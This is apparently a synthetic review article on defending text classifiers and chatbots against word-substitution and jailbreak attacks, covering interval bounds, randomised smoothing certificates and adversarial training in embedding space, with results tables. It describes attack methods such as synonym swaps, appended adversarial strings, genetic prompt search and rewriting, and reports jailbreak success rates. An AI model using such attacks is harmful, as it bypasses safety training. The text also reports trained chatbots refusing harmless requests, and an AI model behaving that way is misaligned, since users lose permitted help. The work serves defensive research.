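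Chains of near-synonyms are a more basic problem. If synonyms must share a code, then a synonym of a synonym must share it too, and so on along the chain. Jia and colleagues tried joining all such chains in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and one of the resulting groups contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Any model that reads only the code for that group is perfectly robust to these substitutions but cannot distinguish praise from criticism.

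SEM avoids one giant group by cutting the chains, but where it cuts them depends on the order in which it processes the words. Suppose that four words lie along a line, with invented positions:

| Word | Position | Codes if SEM processes "irritating" second | Codes if SEM processes "tiresome" second |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.0 | dull | dull |
| tedious | 0.4 | dull | dull |
| tiresome | 0.8 | irritating | dull |
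| irritating | 1.2 | irritating | dull |

In both cases, SEM starts with "dull" and gives the same code to "tedious", the only other word within 0.5. If it processes "irritating" next, it gives that word and "tiresome" a new code. The close synonyms "tedious" and "tiresome" then have different codes, so an attacker can swap one for the other and change the model's input. If SEM processes "tiresome" next instead, it gives that word the same code as "tedious", and then does the same for "irritating". All four words then share a code, although "dull" and "irritating" are 1.2 apart.

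Wang and colleagues found that the defence worked better when it processed common words first than when it used a random order, though even with a random order it was stronger than adversarial training. Word frequency determines which synonyms an attacker can still exploit, but it has little to do with which distinctions matter for the task.

### Pulling synonyms closer

Yang and colleagues offer a softer alternative to merging. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning, keeps a separate vector for each word but trains the embedding table to bring synonyms together. For each word in a training text it adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

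the average distance to its synonyms − the average of min(distance, α) over some random words + α

The penalty falls as synonyms move closer together. It also falls as random words move away, but only until they are at least α away. Ordinary accuracy was lowest without this repulsion, because words with several senses pulled different groups of synonyms together, which is a continuous form of the chain problem.

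The trained vectors represent "substantial" more flexibly than SEM does. On average, the word was 0.0004 from the words in one of its synonym sets, 3.85 from those in the other and 6.69 from those in an unrelated set. The vectors therefore preserve some of the word's connection to its second meaning, but replacing it with a synonym from that second set still moves the input more than half as far as replacing it with an unrelated word.

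The table shows accuracy on IMDB in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The attacked figure for each model is its lowest accuracy under any of four attacks on 1,000 reviews.

| Defence | What it proves | Convolutional: unaltered / attacked | BERT: unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89.7 / 0.6 | 92.4 / 1.9 |
| IBP | The label, for each text whose bounds allow it | 81.7 / 75.9 | – |
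| SEM | The same output within each cluster | 87.6 / 61.5 | 89.9 / 69.2 |
| Triplet training | Nothing | 88.1 / 81.1 | 91.3 / 80.0 |

Triplet training has the best results under attack in the table, but a better attack could lower them, whereas an IBP certificate holds against any attack that uses only the permitted synonyms. Small distances between synonyms do not prove robustness on their own, since a model can change its answer over a very short distance. They should make the IBP boxes smaller and proofs easier, but Yang and colleagues tested their models only with attacks.

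The practical advantage of triplet training is speed. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took 12 minutes instead of 11 for BERT on IMDB. For an LSTM on Yelp, an epoch took 6 minutes with standard training, 16 with triplet training and 610 with IBP. But triplet training needs one vector for each word, so Yang and colleagues had to nearly double BERT's vocabulary, from 30,522 entries to 59,734. When they added fewer words, accuracy under one attack fell from 81.2% to as low as 64.7%.

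### Synonyms outside the list

Whether they use boxes, hulls, zonotopes or codes, the proofs cover only substitutions from the declared synonym list. Jia and colleagues, for example, let an attacker replace an original word with one of its synonyms, but not replace that synonym in turn. They exclude repeated swaps because these can drift away from the original meaning, but an attacker may still find a useful word two swaps away. Their certificates also don't cover insertions, deletions, or replacements that the language model filtered out at test time.

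A defender can add synonyms to the list, but each addition may widen a box or connect two clusters that should stay separate. Leaving words out also weakens the defence, as the results for SEM show. Wang and colleagues reported 89.3% accuracy under attack for BERT on IMDB. When Yang and colleagues allowed attackers up to eight synonyms per word, compared with the four they say the original tests used, accuracy under attack fell to between 69.2% and 75.2%.

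## Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer bounds that limit IBP to small networks, because it certifies the majority vote of a model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. A small change to the input can alter only some of the votes, so the result stays the same if the majority is large enough. The certificate applies to this voting system, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the model itself.

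Randomised smoothing can randomly change either the vectors or the words. Adding noise to the vectors gives a certificate measured as a distance, so the defender still has to check the coverage condition. Changing words at random gives a certificate that applies directly to texts.

### Gaussian noise on the vectors

The method most widely used for images adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate of the input. If there are two labels and the winning one has probability p, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every movement of the input shorter than

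R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019, and *Text-CRS* restates their more general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), in which p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading labels.

The proof considers the worst-case classifier for an attack that moves the input by a distance r in some direction. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label a probability of p under the noise, the one whose probability for that label falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. For noisy copies of the original input to land on the winning label's side with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. The attack reduces this distance by r, so the label keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

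With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A synonym at distance 1 lies outside it. Covering one such swap requires p above 0.977. Two swaps move the text by √2, which requires p above 0.998, and three require p above 0.9997.

Sampling also limits the radius, because the defender can only estimate p. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. The largest possible radius is then about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5 this is 1.9, which covers three swaps at distance 1 each but not four.

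A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. With 256 coordinates per word, noise of σ = 0.5 moves each word's vector by about 8, far more than the synonym does. The base model therefore needs training on noisy vectors, and even that can fail. In the *Text-CRS* experiments, BERT trained with σ = 1.5 was 50% accurate on IMDB, no better than chance. Its accuracy reached 84% when training started from a model already trained with noise of σ = 0.1.

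The paper also compared its radii with the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. In BERT's embedding space, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of the five nearest neighbours and 11% of the fifty nearest. In the GloVe space, a radius of 0.2 covered about 7% of the three nearest. These figures are for changes to a single word, and an attacker who changes several words exceeds the radius sooner.

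### A radius in a learned space

CISS (Zhao et al., 2022) adds the noise later in the process. According to *Text-CRS*, an encoder trained with IBP first maps the text to a learned "semantic space", and the smoothing takes place there. *Text-CRS* objects that this gives a radius only in that space, not in words.

With a learned encoder, the distance the encoded text moves varies from swap to swap, so a radius does not correspond to a fixed number of swaps. The earlier example, in which a radius of 0.3 covered three swaps, relied on a proven limit of 0.1 per swap. If one swap can move the encoded text by 0.4, the same radius may not cover even one.

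Interval bounds on the encoder can show whether a whole substitution set fits inside the radius. If it does, the text is certified against that set. The bounds cover all the swaps together, so they don't convert the radius into a number of words that an attacker can change freely.

### Counting changed words

Smoothing the words themselves produces such a number. The defender makes many mostly blank copies of an n-word text, each keeping only s randomly chosen words. The model classifies each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

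Suppose that an attacker changes d words. If the random selection leaves out all d of them, the original and the altered text produce exactly the same partly blank text, so the model casts the same vote. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s words from n, and C(n−d, s) of them avoid the changed words. The probability of an identical vote is therefore at least C(n−d, s) / C(n, s), and the vote share of any label can shift by at most

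Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) credit this bound to Levine and Feizi, who developed it for images with missing pixels. With two labels, a certificate requires a vote share above 0.5 + Δ. With more labels, the winner must lead every other label by more than 2Δ, because the winner may lose votes while another label gains them.

For a 50-word review of which the model sees five words at a time, the figures are:

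| Words changed | Largest shift in the vote | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.546 | impossible |

No classifier, however accurate, can be certified against seven changes, because the required share of votes would exceed 1. Showing the model fewer words raises the limit. With one word at a time, the limit is 24 changes, but a single random word seldom reveals a reviewer's opinion. With 25 words at a time, one change can shift half of the votes, so no certificate is possible. Certifying even one change therefore requires hiding more than half of the text. Longer texts don't raise the limit if the model sees the same proportion of their words. When it sees one tenth, the limit is still six changes for a text of 500 words.

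This bound doesn't use embeddings, and the defender can blank out the words before the tokeniser splits them, so a synonym with more tokens causes no difficulty. It doesn't use synonym sets either, so the certificate covers any replacement, including "gripping" for "dull", and has the drawbacks of a substitution set that is too wide.

### Drawing from synonym sets

*SAFER* adds noise that resembles the attack by replacing every word at random with one from its perturbation set, a set of related words larger than its list of synonyms. It then takes a vote over the model's predictions on the resulting texts. The attacker may use only the listed synonyms, so the certificate covers T(x) and excludes opposites, provided that the synonym list contains none.

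The proof depends on how much the perturbation sets overlap. Suppose that "dull" and "tedious" each have a set of 100 words, and that 90 words belong to both. The defender can pair the random draws for the two words so that they produce the same replacement 90% of the time. If the attacker changes three words with overlaps of 0.9, all three draws match with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The vote then shifts by at most 0.271, and a two-label certificate needs a share above 0.771. In general, the largest shift is

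q = 1 − the product of the smallest overlaps for the changed words

where the smallest overlap for a word is the one with its least similar synonym's set. The winning label must again lead every other by more than 2q.

In the experiments, the attacker could change every word. A review with 97 replaceable words, the IMDB average that Ivgi and Berant found with their own synonym lists, would need overlaps averaging more than 99.3% to have any chance of a certificate. *SAFER* achieves high overlaps by following chains of synonyms, the same chains that cause problems for synonym codes. If a chain connects fewer than 100 words, every word in the group has the whole group as its perturbation set, so swapping one member for another doesn't change the distribution of the random draws. This is equivalent to giving the group a single code, except that the model sees a random member instead of a fixed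 one. In larger groups, each word keeps only its 100 closest members, so distant members have different sets and the overlap falls.

The limit of 100 was a compromise. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy on unaltered text (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
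| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Small synonym sets overlap too little for a proof, while very large ones distort the text.

In 2020 these results were a clear advance, mainly because the method worked with large pretrained models. Two IBP methods certified 79.74% and 78.74% of the IMDB reviews with a convolutional network, only slightly less than *SAFER*. But *SAFER* also certified 87.35% with BERT, which those methods could not handle. The TextFooler attack had reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1% on the same dataset. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, *SAFER* certified only 24.92%, though this was still more than the 14.00% and 12.36% certified by the IBP methods.

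The paper proves that nobody can improve the bound using the vote shares alone, because some model with the same shares would lose exactly as many votes as the bound allows. A better bound requires different noise or more knowledge of the model.

### Making close synonyms more likely

*Text-CRS* uses noise that favours a word's closest synonyms, whereas *SAFER* draws every word in a perturbation set with equal probability. *Text-CRS* ranks the synonyms by similarity and gives them probabilities that fall in steps. For example, it is more likely to replace "good" with "excellent" than with "admirable".

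The size of an attack is the sum of the ranks of the synonyms used, so the ℓ1 norm in the theorem adds up ranks, not the coordinates of the embeddings. Replacing one word with its fourth-closest synonym counts as 4. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text therefore allows the attacker to replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. The radius is the larger of

(1 / 2ε) log(p_A / p_B) and −(1 / ε) log(1 − p_A + p_B)

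where ε is 5 divided by the number of candidates for each word. With 50 candidates and a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the radius is 16, enough for four swaps to a fourth-closest synonym. With 250 candidates it is 80, but the samples contain more distant words and are harder to classify.

*Text-CRS* compares certified accuracy on 500 texts from each dataset. AG News texts are classified into four topics. The Amazon and IMDB reviews are classified here only as positive or negative, which largely explains why the Amazon figures are much higher than in the original *SAFER* experiments. Each cell gives the certified accuracy as a percentage, first with 50 candidates and then with 250.

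| Dataset and model | *SAFER* | CISS | *Text-CRS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 86.4 / 83.2 | – | 88.8 / 87.0 |
| AG News, BERT | 92.0 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 85.6 | 92.8 / 91.2 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.8 / 80.2 | – | 82.6 / 83.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2 / 86.2 | 84.4 / 83.2 | 93.6 / 87.6 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8 / 77.0 | – | 84.0 / 78.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.4 / 75.8 | 84.8 / 84.0 | 89.6 / 78.8 |

The paper claims to beat both rivals "in all the settings", but *SAFER* is slightly ahead for the Amazon LSTM with 50 candidates, and CISS is well ahead for BERT on IMDB with 250. Some of its other leads are small, such as four texts out of 500 over *SAFER* on AG News with BERT and 50 candidates. Certified accuracy also falls as the required radius grows, so a high percentage doesn't mean the certificates allow many changes.

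*Text-CRS* extends certification to inserted, deleted and reordered words, which the synonym proofs exclude. An insertion normally displaces every later word. The method avoids this by padding each text to a fixed length, placing the new word's vector in a slot at the end and recording the word order separately, so that only one vector changes. The certificate must also cover the change in word order, so the method shuffles the words at random.

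This wider scope accounts for the paper's most prominent claim, a 64% improvement over earlier methods. The comparison averages results across five attacks and scores *SAFER* as zero on the four it was not designed to certify. On TextFooler, the only one of the five that substitutes synonyms, *Text-CRS* certified 88.0% of the attacked texts on average and *SAFER* certified 86.5%.

### CluCERT and the recovery factor

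Wang and colleagues (not the team behind SEM) designed CluCERT for language models that a defender can query but not inspect. A language model first selects the most important words of the input and discards the rest. CluCERT then creates variants by replacing a random selection of the remaining words with substitutes from WordNet and other sources. It embeds these variants, groups them into clusters and counts only the votes from the largest cluster, on the assumption that those texts best preserve the original meaning.

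Multiplying Δ by a recovery factor γ between 0 and 1 tightens the word-level bound, because a vote may stay the same even when the model sees a changed word. Here γ is the highest probability, over all permitted attacks, that the vote differs when at least one changed word is visible. This definition makes the bound correct, but computing γ requires examining every permitted attack.

In practice they set γ to roughly the vote share of the winning label, under what they call "the independence assumption", so the recovery factor is assumed rather than proved. In the earlier two-change example, the assumption lowers the required vote from 0.692 to about 0.619. A text with a vote of 0.65 would therefore receive a certificate that it would not receive under the proven bound.

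The assumption is that samples containing the attacked words are no more likely than average to produce a correct vote. An attacker benefits from choosing words for which this is false. If "dull" is the only clearly negative word in a review, the correct votes will come disproportionately from samples that include it, and an attacker gains those votes by changing the word.

Other parts of the method weaken the guarantee. The proof requires two texts that differ only in hidden words to produce the same filled-in text. But in the paper's example, the filler is a substitute for the hidden word, so changing that word could change the filler. The clustering theorem assumes that clustering raises the winning label's vote share and lowers the others, then concludes that the radius grows. Clustering also changes which votes count, while the original bound applies to all of them. Finally, the radius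 covers only changes to the shortened input, but a swap in the full text might lead the language model to keep different words when shortening it.

The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5 to label the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, sort AG News articles by topic and solve the school maths problems in GSM8K. In the paper's plots, certified accuracy falls as more words are changed, and clustering improves it most on AG News. The table gives the average certified radius in words. RanMASK leaves the gaps blank, SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill them, and both received the same shortened inputs as CluCERT.

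| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds about a tenth of a word to the radius. The radii vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average on SST-2 and GSM8K.

The maths results are hard to reconcile with a valid proof. Certifying even one change requires hiding more than half of the words, which leaves few maths problems solvable. The fillers probably carry information from the hidden words, which would violate the proof's assumptions. The theorem would also guarantee the same answer after replacing "five" with "six", a change that should usually alter it.

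CluCERT may still be a useful empirical defence. With the open-weights model Vicuna, it lowered the TextBugger attack's success rate on AG News to 29.8%, compared with 47.1% for RanMASK. On SST-2, the rates were 41.3% and 52.3%.

### Certified rankings

A website owner may swap words on a page to move it up the search results. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a ranking certified top-K robust if no synonym substitution can lift a document from below position K into the top K. Its method, CertDR, scores many randomly altered versions of each document and ranks the documents by average score.

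The overlap argument from *SAFER* limits how far an attack can raise a document's average. The ranking has a certificate if

score of document K − score of document K+1 > the largest possible rise of any document below K

The attacker edits one document and the scores of the others stay the same, so the rise appears only once in the condition, whereas the shift is doubled in classification. The condition is still hard to meet, because neighbouring documents often have similar scores and long documents contain many words that the attacker can change.

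Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches whose documents average 1,129 words. With BERT as the ranker, they certified the top result for 15.5% of the queries, the top ten for 3.0% and the top twenty for none. Smoothing also made the ranking worse. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant document always comes first, fell for the first ten results from 0.443 to 0.364 with training on altered documents, and to 0.226 without it.

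They also report that an attack improved the rank of 96.7% of its target documents without a defence, 57.0% after ordinary data augmentation and 40.0% with CertDR. The CertDR figure is consistent with the certificates, because a document can rise without entering the top K. But it covers only the queries with a certified top ten, about six of the 200, while the other two figures cover all 200.

### Model calls, errors and labels

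The price of needing no access to the model's layers is a large number of model calls.

| Method | Samples per text | Permitted chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | 5,000 | 1% |
| *Text-CRS* | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| CluCERT | 1,000 | 5% |
| CertDR | 1,000 per document | 5% |

At a thousand texts a second, a *Text-CRS* certificate takes 100 seconds, whereas IBP checked 1,000 reviews in five seconds. Ranking 100 documents with CertDR would take 100,000 model calls for each query. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the defender can't avoid this computation by certifying once and then deploying the original model. A quick estimate of the winning label needs fewer samples, about 100 in *Text-CRS*, but that is still 100 times the computation of an ordinary answer.

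At a permitted error rate of 5%, a defender who certifies 2,000 texts must accept that, on average, up to 100 of the certificates might be wrong. Lowering the error rate or using fewer samples increases the margin the vote needs. With 5,000 samples, two labels and an error rate of 1%, *SAFER* requires an extra lead of 0.046 to allow for sampling error.

Voting also requires a fixed set of labels. A classifier can label each of a thousand altered copies of a film review "positive" or "negative", but a chatbot given a thousand altered copies of a request may produce a thousand different replies, none with a majority. CluCERT could include GSM8K only because each problem's answer is a single number. A defender could sort a chatbot's replies into "refused" and "complied" and certify that label. The certificate would then depend on the sorting method, and two replies with the same label could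 still give the user very different information.

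## Adversarial training in embedding space

Developers can use adversarial training on chatbots, where interval bounds and votes over labels are of little use. The perturbation region around a text rarely contains even one synonym swap, so the coverage condition fails and training on embeddings is not guaranteed to help against an attacker who changes words. In experiments it still often helps a great deal, though much less when the attacker rewrites whole sentences.

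### Training on balls, without a synonym list

Defences built from synonym sets work best when the attacker uses similar sets. SEM, for example, did much worse once attackers could choose from eight synonyms per word. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, use no synonyms at all. (Yang and He also worked on triplet training, which does need them.) Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), moves the embeddings of each training text by

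δ = δ0 + ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss at the starting point δ0. This is close to the single step of Miyato and colleagues. The starting point is a short vector, at most 0.05 long. Its coordinates have random sizes, but they take their signs from the perturbation of the same text in the previous pass through the data. The main step has length ε = 0.2.

The usual alternative is PGD, which takes several steps, each needing another backward pass. On 1,000 film reviews, the one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of coordinates, so the extra steps changed little. The perturbations of a review in successive epochs agreed in 77% to 97% of coordinates, which is why FAT reuses the signs. FAT needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, while PGD with five steps needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much computation as ten epochs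 of PGD.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT classifiers under TextFooler. QNLI is a sentence-pair task, and DBPedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Flooding-X is a defence that stops the training loss from falling to zero.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| PGD on embeddings, 10 epochs | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 66.5 |
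| Flooding-X | 40.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 92.0 |

Models trained with FAT classified unaltered text at least as accurately as ordinarily trained models on all four datasets. FAT therefore preserved accuracy much better than IBP, which lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB by eight points, though IBP also provides a proof of robustness.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from FAT's specific method. After ten epochs, its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was only 37.8%, slightly below Flooding-X's, and most of the improvement came in the next twenty. When Yang and colleagues also trained with PGD for 30 epochs, using about three times as much computation, it did almost as well as FAT. Long training on perturbed embeddings seems to matter more than how the developer computes the perturbation. The researchers report no 30-epoch run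 of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from longer training alone.

Most of the baseline figures for the first three datasets also come from an earlier paper. Yang and colleagues ran the baselines themselves on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and FAT's lead shrank. Under TextFooler on IMDB, accuracy was 14.5% with ordinary training, 66.8% with an older method that also perturbs embeddings, and 74.4% with FAT. These results still strengthen the case for embedding-space training in general.

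### How a short step can protect against a long one

FAT's ε is the length of the main step for the whole text. If that step is spread evenly over the 268 words of an average review in this study, each word moves by about 0.012. In the *Text-CRS* experiments, it took a radius of 2 in BERT's embedding space to cover about half of each word's five nearest neighbours. The two studies' scales may differ somewhat, but FAT's region is clearly much too small to contain the synonyms.

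Direction offers a partial explanation. If the loss is roughly linear near a text, then moving the embedding by a vector r changes the loss by

‖g‖ × ‖r‖ × cos(angle between r and g)

The training perturbation points along the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient is 1, while the direction to a synonym depends on the embedding table. In the 768 dimensions of BERT's embeddings, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, and an attacker who picks the best of 50 candidates can expect about 0.08. A synonym at distance 1 then raises the loss only as much as a step of 0.08 along the gradient, whereas FAT trains on steps of 0.2. If the attacker changes k words, the total effect is at most that of a step of 0.08√k. By this estimate, a model that withstands FAT's perturbation should also withstand about six such swaps.

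The estimate is rough because synonym directions are not random. A substitute that is slightly more positive than the original word may well lie along the gradient of a sentiment classifier. The loss also curves, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance, so moving five times as far multiplies it by 25. Training can therefore leave the loss flat close to a text but steep further out, and only attacks with real words can show whether this has happened.

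The results for different values of ε fit this explanation better than the idea that FAT protects by enclosing synonyms. Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at ε = 0.2, changed little between 0.1 and 0.4, and then declined along with accuracy on unaltered text. If the protection depended on enclosing synonyms, larger balls should have improved accuracy under attack.

### Training on the synonyms themselves

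A defender who does have a synonym list can use it to shape the perturbations. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, the paper that proposed convex hulls, trains on points inside the hull of each word's synonyms. Its method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces a word's vector with a weighted average

η1 v(s1) + η2 v(s2) + … + ηm v(sm)

whose weights are never negative and sum to 1. The search adjusts the weights, which vary continuously, so it can follow a gradient. In the earlier two-dimensional example, weights of 0.5 on the original word, 0.3 on synonym A and 0.2 on synonym B give the point (0.36, 0.22), where there is no word. If the loss were linear, the worst point of the hull would always be a corner, and so a real word. Because the loss is not linear, the worst point can lie in the interior, and ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the weights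 towards a single synonym.

In a comparison using RoBERTa on IMDB, Yang and colleagues found that this worked worse than a ball drawn without any knowledge of synonyms, though one would expect it to work better. BERT-Attack draws its replacements from a masked language model, and TextBugger combines word swaps with changes to individual characters.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ASCC | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|
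| TextFooler | 14.5 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.6 | 48.1 | 55.1 |
| TextBugger | 25.5 | 53.3 | 76.8 |

They re-implemented ASCC with the synonyms and settings of the original paper and trained it for about ten hours. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 2.3% after five hours, 18.3% after seven and 51.9% after ten, so more training might have raised it further. The attacks also used their own rules to choose replacements, which puts any method with a fixed synonym list at a disadvantage. I still think the test is fair, because a real attacker won't keep to the defender's list. It doesn't show which method would do better against an attacker restricted to the listed synonyms.

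Ivgi and Berant trained on altered texts instead of altered vectors. Earlier work had usually attacked a finished model, added the successful texts to the training data and retrained once. Ivgi and Berant generated new texts at every training step, so that the texts could be matched to the model as it changed. Even random members of T(x) gave more robustness than the one-off method and made training about ten times faster. Searching for the worst members took longer but improved robustness further. These results are for their own filtered substitution set, so they can't be compared directly with FAT's accuracy under TextFooler.

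The fast gradient projection method (FGPM), from 2021, lies between the two approaches. For each synonym s of a word w, it estimates the change in the loss as

(v(s) − v(w)) · g

and picks the synonym with the highest value. This is the same linear estimate as before, but now it ranks real words, and the model trains on a text that an attacker could submit. The method still needs a synonym list, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the synonym gets further from the original word.

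### Stronger attacks and rewritten sentences

TextFooler uses only the model's outputs. Yang and colleagues also tested GBDA, an attack that uses gradients computed from the model's parameters to find texts the model misclassifies. It reduced FAT's accuracy to 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG News, compared with 70.8% and 62.3% under TextFooler. Ordinary BERT classifiers were right only 0.4% of the time on both datasets, so the training still made a large difference. On QNLI, however, Flooding-X was more accurate than FAT under GBDA, at 47.8% to 42.3%.

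The results were much worse for an attack called MAYA, which rephrases sentences as well as replacing words. On 600 IMDB reviews, accuracy was 4.3% with ordinary training, 9.3% with Flooding-X and 8.8% with FAT. Yang and colleagues say FAT provides an essential defence here too, pointing out that the attack needed about 680 queries per review instead of 510. I don't see how that description fits a defence that fails on nine reviews out of ten. Some of MAYA's rewrites may have changed the correct label, but that would make all three models look worse than they are, not just the one trained with FAT.

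The linear argument doesn't apply to such rewrites, because a rephrased sentence usually has a different number of tokens and so can't be produced by shifting the original's token embeddings.

### Continuous adversarial training of chatbots

For a chatbot, the attacker wants a harmful reply instead of a wrong label. In the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each safety example therefore consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a safe reply s, which is always the same short refusal. The inner search looks for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The model then trains to minimise

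−log p(s | E(x) + δ) + log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(a | q)

where E(x) stands for the token embeddings of the request, and q and a are an ordinary request and its answer. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful, since a model could satisfy the first two by refusing everything.

The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost stop rewarding the model for lowering this term once it falls below a threshold, and they train on seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It measures how far the probabilities of the two replies have moved from the original model's and trains towards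 a fixed difference between these shifts, so widening the difference further does not lower the loss.

Their choice of ε, 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, says little about synonyms until it is compared with the distances between tokens. Two vectors of the same length m, with a cosine of c, are

m √(2(1 − c))

apart. For this to be no more than 0.1m, the cosine must be at least 0.995. The paper's appendix lists a larger radius of 0.3 for two of the models, but even that would require a cosine of 0.955. Tokens that close together are rarely synonyms, so a reworded request will almost always fall outside the region.

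Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that CAT made models more resistant to text attacks. They tested 40 harmful requests with several kinds of attack. One appends a string of tokens found by search, another evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and a third has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after CAT.

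| Model | Appended string | Genetic search | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70 / 5 | 12.5 / 5 | 27.5 / 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25 / 5 | 12.5 / 2.5 | 40 / 40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5 / 17.5 | 65 / 0 | 90 / 77.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42.5 / 5 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The perturbations account for much of the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's objective but without perturbations, the appended string's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, rising for one model and falling for the other. With a single gradient step instead of ten, CAPO still cut the success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%, consistent with what Yang and colleagues found for classifiers.

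They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to perturbed embeddings and its resistance to appended strings, and suggest using the first as a proxy for the second because it takes less compute to measure. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives for just four models, all of them versions of Gemma with different training settings. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the proxy would work across different models or for other attacks.

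CAT gave no protection against repeated rewriting on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO reduced the attack's success rate from 40% to 0% on Phi-3-mini, so embedding-space training can sometimes help a model resist rewritten requests. Every trained model still fails when an attacker can perturb the embeddings without limit. The training changes how a model behaves near the embeddings of known harmful requests, and how far the change extends beyond them seems to vary with the model and the training objective.

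The wording of the training data also matters. Its harmful requests were mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the trained models might refuse a command, even a harmless one, but answer the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. They therefore tested polite versions of the harmful requests. CAT lowered their success rate from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr, another seven-billion-parameter model, but CAPO raised it from 5% to 10% on Gemma. The Zephyr model trained with CAT also refused 217 of 5,700 general-knowledge questions, none of which the original model had refused.

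### Moving the centre of the ball

If the balls lie too far from an attacker's rewordings, the defender can move them. *MIXAT* (2025) centres them on paraphrases of each harmful request as well as on the request itself. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the method adds the region

{ E(x′) + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

to the one that CAT uses. A language model writes the paraphrases by applying various strategies of persuasion. By default, half of the training batches perturb paraphrases and the other half perturb the original requests. The paraphrases deal with large changes of wording, including changes in the number of tokens, and gradient steps then explore the space around each one.

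The table shows results for Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if it succeeds when asked directly or through any of six kinds of attack.

| Training | Paraphrase attack | Appended string | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Balls around requests (released CAT model) | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
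| Paraphrases and balls, separately | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Balls around requests and paraphrases | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| The same, plus appended strings | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

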